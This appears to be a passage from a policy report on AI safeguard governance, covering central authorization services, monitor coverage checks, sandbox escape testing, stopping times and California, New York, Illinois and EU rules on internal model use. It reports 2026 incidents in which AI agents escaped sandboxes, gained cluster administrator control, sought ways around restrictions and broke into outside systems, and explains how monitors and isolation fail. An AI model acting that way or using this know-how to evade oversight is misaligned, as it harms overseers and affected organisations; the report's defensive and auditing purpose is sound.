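A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. A researcher with a copy of the weights on a computing cluster can bypass it by loading them with other software. Some research needs this kind of access. For example, training changes the weights directly, and studying a model's internal workings requires reading its activations.

The company can move enforcement closer to the weights by configuring the cluster to block jobs that lack a permit, or by keeping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to approved software. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. It has also set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which limits what a model can reach even if someone bypasses the gateway to start it. None of these measures would be reliable against an agent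 with administrator control of the cluster, which OpenAI's agents briefly had in July.

The service can also make the correct decision and still rely on a faulty safeguard. It may require a verified sandbox and get an accurate report that the sandbox passed its tests, but a capable model may still find a flaw that the tests missed. The decision then gives staff false confidence. This is a reason to require a monitor as well as a sandbox.

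Shared credentials cause trouble earlier in the process, because the service can't tell which agent sent a request. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for the entity in a computer system that is granted permissions and serves as the unit of accountability. If thousands of agents use one credential, as OpenAI's research workloads did with its package store, they are a single principal. The service can't revoke a misbehaving agent's access without stopping all the others, and its log won't show which agent misbehaved.

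Giving each agent an identity solves part of this. The request should also name the person responsible for the agent and any agent that launched it, since an agent might otherwise get around a refusal by starting a helper with more permissions. XACML can already express rules for requests that involve several parties, such as a rule that a large payment needs two people's approval.

Anyone who can edit the policy can also get around it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of checking whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a file. One has to check whether he has access, then whether he can change the access list, then whether he can change who may change the list, and so on. Similarly, an agent that writes infrastructure code may have no right to switch off a monitor but may still be able to propose a change to the policy file. Changes to the policy therefore need at least as much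 protection as the runs it governs.

### One error everywhere

A central service can also spread one mistake to every surface at once, as Google found on June 12, 2025, with Service Control. This system checks whether requests to Google Cloud have permission and are within their usage limits. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report.

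On May 29, Google had added code to Service Control for a new kind of usage check. It released the code region by region, the usual precaution against this kind of failure. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and no such policy existed yet, so the gradual release didn't test it. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields.

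Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40. In one of the largest regions, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because too many restarting programs requested data at once and overloaded the database. Some products took longer, and Cyber Security News reported that dozens of services were down for up to seven hours. The failure also took down Google's status page, so the company took about an hour to post its first public notice.

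If a central service for AI permissions failed like this, it could stop a company's products, research and tests at the same time. If the service instead treated blank fields as "no safeguards required", every surface would keep running without protection, and the error would be harder to notice.

Duplicating the service doesn't protect against an error that every copy shares. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* notes that a policy engine can be a federation of systems. This protects against broken machines, but not against a bad policy that every system applies. Google Cloud's report on a power failure at a UK data center in October 2026 describes a similar problem in physical equipment. The site had a main controller and a standby to start its generators. Both ran identical logic and used the same sensors, which detected voltage on a power line that staff had disconnected from the building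 for repairs. When the other line failed, neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out. The disruption lasted more than six hours.

The same effect can weaken safeguards that look independent. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1% of runs and a monitor in 2%. If the failures are unrelated, they happen together in 0.02% of runs. Now suppose a central service sets up both safeguards and gets both wrong in 0.5% of runs. They then fail together in about 0.52% of runs, 26 times as often.

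Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize any mechanism that all users share and depend on. A central authorization service is such a mechanism, but the company can reconcile it with this advice by centralizing the decision and keeping some protections outside the service. For example, a cluster that blocks internet traffic by default should keep doing so whatever the authorization service returns.

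Staged rollout is the other main protection. Google promised to spread policy data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, and to keep every new feature in critical software off by default. An AI company could also run a new policy alongside the old one for a few days, enforcing only the old one, and examine each request that the two would handle differently.

A gradual rollout of changes to AI safeguard policies would do better to start with low-privilege internal work. Google's gradual releases start with internal projects, which makes sense when the main worry is upsetting customers. But internal AI agents may have the widest access of all, so a policy that accidentally removes a protection could do the most harm there.

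Gradual rollout also conflicts with the need to withdraw permissions quickly. Zanzibar's designers worked hard to prevent checks from using old permissions, but the 2025 outage was so widespread because new data reached everywhere in seconds. A reasonable compromise is to withdraw an individual user's or agent's permission immediately but stage every change to the general rules. Google's bad policy concerned a usage limit, so even a restrictive change can be dangerous to release everywhere at once.

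### Failing open or closed

A company must also decide what happens when the service gives no answer. A system that fails open carries on without the check, and one that fails closed refuses the request. Google uses both approaches. Pang and colleagues explain that products using Zanzibar have to deny access if they receive no authorization, whereas Google said after the 2025 outage that it would redesign Service Control to fail open. The difference is sensible because showing a stranger someone's private photos does irreversible harm, while letting a customer exceed a usage limit for an hour uses some of Google's computing time.

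People who worked with XACML argued over its rule that enforcement points must refuse access if they can't carry out an obligation. One contributor to the OASIS mailing list, whose father had just been in surgery, hoped the hospital's system didn't follow this rule, since it might have withheld an earlier X-ray if it couldn't carry out an attached obligation, such as sending an email. Someone replied that whoever wrote the policy had added the obligation for a reason, and that if the system ignored it, data might go out unencrypted without anyone knowing.

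Both had a point, and AI deployments differ too much for one answer to suit them all. A company can often avoid the choice by falling back on a fixed set of strong safeguards, which needs no central decision.

| Surface | A sensible response when no decision arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Consumer app | Keep answering with all standard safeguards and honor no exemptions |
| Staff coding agent | Continue inside its own workspace, but hold any action that affects other systems |
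| Cyber evaluation without classifiers | Stop when the current permit expires |
| Training run | Save the weights and pause |
| Emergency stop | Work without contacting the service at all |

How much failing closed disrupts research depends on how often the service fails. At Zanzibar's level of availability, the service would be down for less than two minutes per quarter, which researchers would hardly notice. A single worldwide failure of 40 minutes would equal nearly eight years of downtime at that rate. After one or two such failures, managers would face pressure to let runs continue unchecked, much as Microsoft stopped replacing its keys after an outage.

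### What AI companies have disclosed

The nearest public example of centralized authorization at an AI company is one sentence in Anthropic's August 2026 account of its security work. The company was building controls on the systems that run models for its own staff, to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than it had just introduced. Those mitigations included a real-time classifier and broader monitoring of internal agents.

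This sounds like an enforcement point that refuses, or at least corrects, a run without safeguards. But Anthropic hasn't explained whether one service makes the decision, which surfaces it covers, how exemptions work or what happens when it fails. The word "accidentally" suggests a control against mistakes, which a determined employee or agent may find easy to get around. Anthropic also hadn't finished the controls when it wrote about them.

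Anthropic now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which a central decision service would need to identify which service is making a request. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts from recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found various misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox. A check before each run might have caught some of these misconfigurations.

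Other disclosed arrangements are partial. OpenAI's default use of Auto-Review and its shared misuse classifiers suggest a company-wide policy, but the company hasn't described a service that checks for these safeguards before every run. Anthropic centrally sets and enforces seat limits in its Cyber Verification Program, but these limits apply to customers.

No AI company has published a comparison of safeguard failures before and after it centralized these decisions, or a count of the unprotected runs that its central system refused. The evidence for centralizing comes from file permissions and cloud services, where it clearly works at very large scale, although it occasionally causes failures that are just as widespread. Those systems didn't have to handle thousands of agents that search for ways around a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

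In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that independent assurance at frontier AI companies extended beyond narrow technical claims to the companies' own controls. It largely excluded internal use of unreleased models. They propose auditing the systems around a model, including who can access unreleased versions and whether monitoring works in live use. They argue that much of this work needs ordinary IT and security auditing skills and relatively little expertise in advanced AI.

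## Checking that safeguards remain in force

A policy can require a monitor on every run, and a central service can block any run without one, but neither shows that the monitor is working. People seldom complain when a safeguard breaks, so the company has to look for failures itself. It can do this in several ways, mostly borrowed from computer security, but each misses some kinds of failure.

### Listing every surface

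A company first needs a list of the places where its models run, because it can't test safeguards in a deployment it has forgotten. Asking each team will miss deployments that the teams have also forgotten, so automatic records are more reliable. For example, large models need specialized chips, so logs of chip use will show a weekend experiment that nobody registered.

Two independent lists also give a rough idea of how many surfaces are on neither. Suppose a survey of teams finds 40 surfaces and chip logs find 30, with 24 on both lists. The survey found 24 of the 30 surfaces in the logs, or 80%. If it found 80% of all surfaces, there are about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate of four is probably too low, because obscure surfaces are likely to be missing from both lists.

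OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. Every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing jobs, connects to this system.

### Comparing settings and sending test requests

Once a company has its list, software can compare each surface's live settings with the baseline every few minutes. This catches a classifier that someone has switched off, but it misses a baseline that was wrong from the start or a component that has failed even though its settings are correct.

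The company can use test requests to check that a classifier is still blocking what it should. It chooses a harmless text that the classifier must always block, sends it through every public product and internal deployment as a user would, and raises an alarm if the model answers. Antivirus programs have long had a harmless test file for the same purpose. The company should also send a request that ought to get a normal answer, because a deployment that is down would appear to block everything.

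If a surface has an exemption, the model should answer the test text until the exemption ends, and the classifier should block it afterwards. This check would reveal whether an evaluator's key still has its exemption in the third week of a two-week test.

Faults that affect only part of the traffic take many tests to find. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 sent about 0.8% of a model's requests to the wrong servers. If those servers had lacked a classifier, a single test would have had a 99.2% chance of missing the problem. A 95% chance of finding it would have required about 373 tests, since 0.992^373 is about 0.05. Running that many would take more than two weeks at one test an hour, or just over six hours at one a minute. Each test would have to start a new conversation, because the routing tended to keep a user on the same server.

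Testing with a fixed text also shows only that the classifier is connected. To find out whether it still recognizes attacks, the company needs to test it with varied and realistic requests.

Monitors need similar tests that use harmless imitations of misbehavior instead of forbidden requests. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because real work can produce behavior that nobody thought to test for. In July, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed unwanted actions that its existing evaluations missed. It paused access and wrote new evaluations based on those actions.

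### Testing network isolation

The simplest isolation test is a small program inside the sandbox that tries to reach outside addresses, but it tries only the routes its author thought of. For example, a program that tried only to open web pages would have missed the gap in domain-name lookups that led to OpenAI's September incident.

Models can look for less obvious routes. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run escape attempts in which the model first examines the sandbox's configuration, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. OpenAI has several of its strongest models work together to attack its training environment, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI says this work has found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The last is especially relevant because OpenAI's leaders had overlooked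 the importance of messages between agents before the July intrusion.

Failed escape attempts are weaker evidence than they appear. If a model tries *n* times and never gets out, its chance of success could still be as high as about 3/*n* per attempt, at 95% confidence. After 300 failures, that upper limit is about 1%. At that rate, if the model seriously tries to escape in one run out of 100, the company could expect one escape in 10,000 runs. Anthropic recommends testing at length beforehand for much the same reason.

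### Noticing when a monitor goes silent

When a monitor raises no alerts, it may be broken, or the agents it watches may be behaving well. The usual way to tell is a heartbeat, a short signal that the monitor sends every minute or so. If the signal stops, a separate system alerts someone.

A monitor can keep sending its heartbeat after it has stopped receiving transcripts, so the company also needs to compare the number of tool calls the monitor reviews with the number logged by the servers that run the models. If the servers log a million and the monitor reviews 990,000, then 10,000 went unchecked, and staff can trace which product or internal deployment they came from. Heartbeats and counts would not catch a monitor that reads everything but flags nothing because someone has changed its instructions, but a planted test action would.

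With hindsight, the checks would probably have done as follows against four of the 2026 failures.

| Check | Open connection at Irregular | No reasoning monitor on OpenAI's July tests | Unknown flaw in OpenAI's package store | Name-lookup gap in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory of surfaces and their safeguards | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison of settings | Only with an agreed baseline | Only if the baseline required a monitor | No | Possibly |
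| Planted test action | No | Yes | No | No |
| Simple connection test | Yes | No | No | Only if it tried name lookups |
| Escape attempts by a model | Yes | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Count of reviewed actions | No | Yes | No | No |

### OpenAI's rules after July

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run with tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

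OpenAI set a stricter rule for Astra, then an upcoming model that the company thought might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The rule required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, including for ordinary staff work. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements.

A weakness of capability thresholds is that the stricter rule applies only after somebody has judged how capable the model is. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 7, so staff could have used the model with tools before then without the extra requirement. In November, OpenAI had a simpler position. It monitored all internal use with tools and, according to 日本時事新聞, everything its frontier models produced in research and internal deployment. It also monitored most external uses.

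The August rules also set time limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a major change from June, when staff found a real problem and let the run continue.

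The September incident was an early test of the new rules. A person started reviewing the case three minutes after monitoring detected it, but the run continued for hours. If the alert was top priority, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier. OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

Control Room addresses the slow shutdown. When a monitor or a person triggers a stop, Control Room marks the job, and the servers reject its next request for model output. OpenAI says this takes at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the servers briefly reuse earlier permissions, and the company is trying to eliminate it. Researchers' own programs don't need a working stop function, because the servers do the blocking.

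If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs get no model output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reported that OpenAI was extending this protection to its other research. Control Room is therefore a working central enforcement point, but OpenAI describes it as checking whether a job may continue, not whether each of the job's safeguards is on.

A severe case could now take about an hour to stop: 30 minutes to produce an alert, 30 for people to consider it, and 35 seconds to carry out the stop. On July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. The last step takes only about 1% of the new total, so further savings have to come from earlier alerts and quicker decisions. OpenAI already automates one decision, using software that stops a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet.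 But cutting off the model's output doesn't stop a program that an agent has already started on another computer.

### Anthropic, outside evaluators and other developers

Anthropic now blocks escape attempts during its tests in real time and uses a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, which it had paused for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them.

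Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. The share it doesn't cover is unknown, and reviewing activity afterward can't stop harm before it happens. Anthropic reasonably started with the most autonomous internal agents in using sandboxes or live classifiers. Its August account gives no deadline for responding to an alert.

The practices Anthropic requires of outside evaluators apply to any cyber tests they run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. An evaluator that needs internet access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, but it hasn't explained how it verifies that its partners do.

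In August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its testing partners. If every developer writes separate rules, a contractor such as Irregular may have to follow several sets at once. Shared rules would make mistakes less likely. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help develop common practices with the industry. These could later inform formal standards, but the institute doesn't intend to impose requirements.

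Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to have published comparable figures for coverage or stopping times. Both gave METR private information about their internal monitoring early in 2026, so the lack of public figures doesn't mean they have no monitoring.

### False alarms, cost and staff privacy

Serious misbehavior is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents complete 10 million sessions in a week and 100 of them involve serious misbehavior. A monitor that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 will raise about 10,095 alerts, of which 95 are real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 42 people working full time.

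Reviewers who see 99 false alarms for every real one will be tempted to dismiss the next alert quickly. Anthropic found that staff had wrongly dismissed warnings about its training environments, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly avoids this problem by making a pause the default, but it covers only the most severe alerts. If many of those are false, researchers will want the rule relaxed. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that monitoring can miss problems.

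Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing this applies to. If monitored work made up a tenth of the total, monitoring would add 2% to all computing, and if it made up half, 10%. A company under pressure could save money by narrowing its definition of the work that needs monitoring.

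A monitor for employees' AI agents also reads what employees write to the agents and any messages and documents the agents open. Employees may reasonably worry that a manager will use these records to judge their work. A company could restrict human reviewers to flagged sessions, record who opens each one, and forbid any use of the data beyond this review. Measuring coverage raises few privacy problems, because no one has to read the reviewed actions to count them.

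### Audits of the company's own claims

A company that reports its own safeguard coverage chooses what to count. It can truthfully say that it monitors all tool use on the surfaces it knows about, yet miss tool use on others. An auditor can find such gaps by comparing the company's list of surfaces with records of computing use, then sending unannounced tests through surfaces the company didn't choose.

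Internal auditors would be well placed to do this work regularly. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. They expect tests of a model's own behavior to go out of date fastest, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing. Audits of access controls and monitoring stay useful for longer, and audits of committees and decision-making stay useful longest. That suggests auditing a company's safeguards more often than its committees and decision-making. Automated checks could run continuously between audits.

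Internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs. Outside auditors are more independent, but giving them logs and code creates another security risk. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to limit that risk, such as tiered access, secure rooms, and access that expires. They also consider a mixed team, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists.

Outside experts have already found problems this way. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

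These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses that insiders have missed. They don't establish that a safeguard was on during a given day, which requires continuous records. GovAI argues for embedded assessments, which can examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports independent assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) favors letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. This division of work seems sensible because the companies know their systems best but have the most to lose from reporting a gap.

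### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers should be able to use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

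OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI models gain new and complex abilities that make them harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

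OpenAI published the proposal eight days after the September incident. The safety case for that run relied on isolation and detection, but it also needed evidence that staff or software could stop the run after an alert.

Ignoring the chance that the shutdown fails can make a run look much safer than it is. Suppose isolation fails in 1% of runs, monitoring detects 95% of those failures, and the shutdown works 90% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is 0.145%, nearly three times the 0.05% estimated from detection alone.

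A safety case would help most if the company linked each claim to an ongoing check. If an isolation test failed, for instance, the approval that relied on it would lapse until someone fixed the problem. Without such links, a carefully argued safety case could stay approved for months after its evidence went out of date. An outside reviewer would also have to look for missing steps in the argument, which are harder to spot than weak ones.

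### Figures to ask a company for

A customer, regulator or journalist can ask useful questions about a company's safeguards without access to its code. The company would find it difficult to improve its results on these measures by changing definitions alone.

| Figure | How the company should measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Share of tool-using activity monitored | Reviewed actions divided by all actions in server logs, separately for each surface |
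| Age of open exemptions | The number open, the median age, the oldest, and how many have passed their end date |
| Time to stop a run | From the first forbidden action to the last effect, in unannounced drills, with the slowest result |
| Detection rate | Share of varied, planted test actions that the monitor flags |
| Monitor downtime | Total minutes without reports, and how many runs continued during them |
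| Last isolation test | Its date, the model that tried to escape, and the number of attempts |
| Wrongly dismissed alerts | Share of a random sample of dismissed alerts that a second reviewer considers real |

Extremes matter more than averages for exemptions and stopping times. If a company has nine exemptions that are a week old and one that is two years old, the median age is a week, but the oldest exemption deserves attention first.

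OpenAI's 35-second figure covers only part of the stopping time, because it is measured from when someone decides to intervene. Its statement that it monitors all internal tool use would also be more useful with a supporting count. A company has good reason not to reveal publicly which surface has a gap before fixing it, but it could tell an auditor and publish the totals.

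## What the law requires for models used inside the company

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover some internal use of AI models, though they don't require AI companies to publish figures like these. The European Union's AI Act probably covers some internal use too. The state laws mainly require companies to describe and report their risks. They let companies choose their safeguards, but a company can be fined for breaking its own published rules.

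The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties about internal use apply only to large developers.

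### When a model counts as deployed

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025), a company deploys a model when it gives an outside party access to use, change or copy it, or to build it into another program. Use by the company's own staff is therefore not deployment. Giving an outsider access mainly for development or evaluation, such as a contractor's safety test, doesn't count either. New York has the same definition, and Illinois adds research to the exempt purposes.

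A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model outside the company. In the report, a large developer summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A model used only internally doesn't require a report, but other duties begin before external deployment.

| Law | Duties that don't depend on release | Duty on release | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
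| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Transparency report | None required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus registration | Transparency report | None required, but the regulator can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, plus registration; framework from 2028 | Transparency report | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
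| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports, for models within the Act's scope | Detailed model report | AI Office can demand information and impose fines |

### California's duties on internal use

A large developer in California must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

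A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

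Every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft called the bill "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for companies' safety plans. That is still broadly true of the final law, but a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case.

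If a company promises in its framework to have a monitor on every internal agent, running agents without one could violate SB 53. If the company makes no such promise, the same conduct may be legal under SB 53. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement can be true.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. These protections matter more for internal models than for public ones, because there may be no outside user to notice a problem.

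### New York's registration and Illinois's audits

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar to California's law but somewhat stricter. The framework must describe the company's approach "in detail", and the state must agree to any alternative to the three-month schedule. Each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

A large developer also has to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but doesn't list its internal models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it might use to require more information.

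The New York law covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It could be hard to tell whether that includes a model that runs on servers in Texas for an engineer in Manhattan. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's law has no such express limit and may therefore apply to companies outside California.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure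 rules, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Because the law requires companies to follow their frameworks, an auditor could check whether a promised monitor was running. But the audit doesn't test the framework against a minimum level of protection, so a company with modest promises and good records might get a better report than one with ambitious promises and a few lapses. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

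### How the EU rules reach internal models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Under the Act, a company can put a system "into service" by supplying it only for its own use. Kwon and Casper argue that this can include internal deployment, such as a coding agent for staff.

It is harder to tell when the rules for general-purpose models apply, because the Act's provision on scope mentions such models only when a company places them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. If a company builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as being on the market. They conclude that the rules would cover most internal models in operational use.

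That conclusion may be too strong. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risk from the most capable models, should always remain subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding.

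EU law requires more than disclosure for the models it covers. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They still set their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper note that this could let a company describe its internal environment as low-risk and use weaker safeguards there.

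The code also requires detailed reports on each model's capabilities and evaluations, but only when the company places the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents.

### The research exemption and the 2026 tests

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.

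The exclusion fits OpenAI's internal research model fairly well, since the company never planned to release it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because Sol is also a public product, and testing a model already on the EU market isn't pre-release testing. Part of the case could therefore depend on whether each test came before the model's release.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test became real-world testing once the model was attacking real companies. The AI companies could reply that the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, whereas they had intended to keep their models in a sandbox. Their reply seems to fit the wording better, but it would oddly give a company that isolated its model carelessly fewer duties than one that ran a planned field trial.

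Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption would cover, for example, a deliberately flawed model built for safety research, but not the use of AI to speed up commercial development. Capability tests of a commercial model fall between these two cases.

### The Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission's AI Office has asked both companies for information about the summer's incidents. It had first decided that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies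 monitor the use of their models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open formal proceedings that month, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) noted that the decision might slip into January. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

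The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could open proceedings without having found a violation, and the companies could still argue that the Act doesn't apply to their tests.

### Gaps in the rules for internal use

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules for internal deployment. One is that the rules' scope is unclear. California and New York, for instance, refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it. Whether use is extensive could depend on how many employees use a model, how long they have used it or how much the company relies on its work. Illinois has since copied the wording.

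Another gap is that internal models can change faster than companies have to report on them. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are important enough to disclose. The EU code requires an update after certain changes, such as access to additional tools, but only if the company has reason to believe the changes materially undermine its earlier safety argument.

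The last gap is that regulators know much less than the companies do. Public products produce complaints, news stories and independent research, while an internal model may produce none. California and New York ask for summaries rather than test results and don't provide for independent verification. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying wouldn't apply until the model left the company's custody.

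The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic fit this account. Regulators could ask detailed questions because Hugging Face and the AI companies had already made the incidents public. Illinois's audits address part of the problem, but Kwon and Casper wrote before that law passed.

### A template for internal-use reports

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published a guide to help companies satisfy California law, New York law and the EU code with one kind of report. In the guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a company write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would describe its safeguards and the remaining risks, and argue why the model is safe to use.

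Linking reports to models rather than the calendar matters because a model's period of internal use can end before the next quarterly summary is due. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a six-week period starts at a random point in a 13-week reporting cycle, there is about a 54% chance (7/13) that it ends before a summary is due.

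The template sets out indicators to report for each combination of risk factor and threat. Companies would report insider-threat indicators mainly to regulators, in confidence. To save effort, they could generally limit their reporting to their most capable or highest-risk internal model. That seems reasonable, but identifying the highest-risk model takes care, since a slightly weaker model that runs without refusals or monitoring could be more dangerous than the company's most capable one.

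Maheshwari and colleagues say all three frameworks require reports on the risks of internal use. The state laws require only a summary of any assessment the company has made, which is less than the template calls for. A company could follow the template voluntarily, and a regulator could use it to judge whether a very short summary is good enough.

### A contractor's test that reaches a real company

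A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. In 2027, a large developer gives an unreleased frontier model to a contractor, which tests the model's hacking ability with the classifiers off. Someone has left the sandbox connected to the internet. The model guesses a password, enters a retailer's database and reads customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. On May 3, the developer discovers the incident while reviewing old transcripts.

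The developer doesn't owe a transparency report, because evaluation by a contractor isn't deployment. It must report the break-in to the states only if it is a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in the same way. Any of four things can qualify:

- Unauthorized access to the model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
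- Loss of control of the model that causes death or injury.
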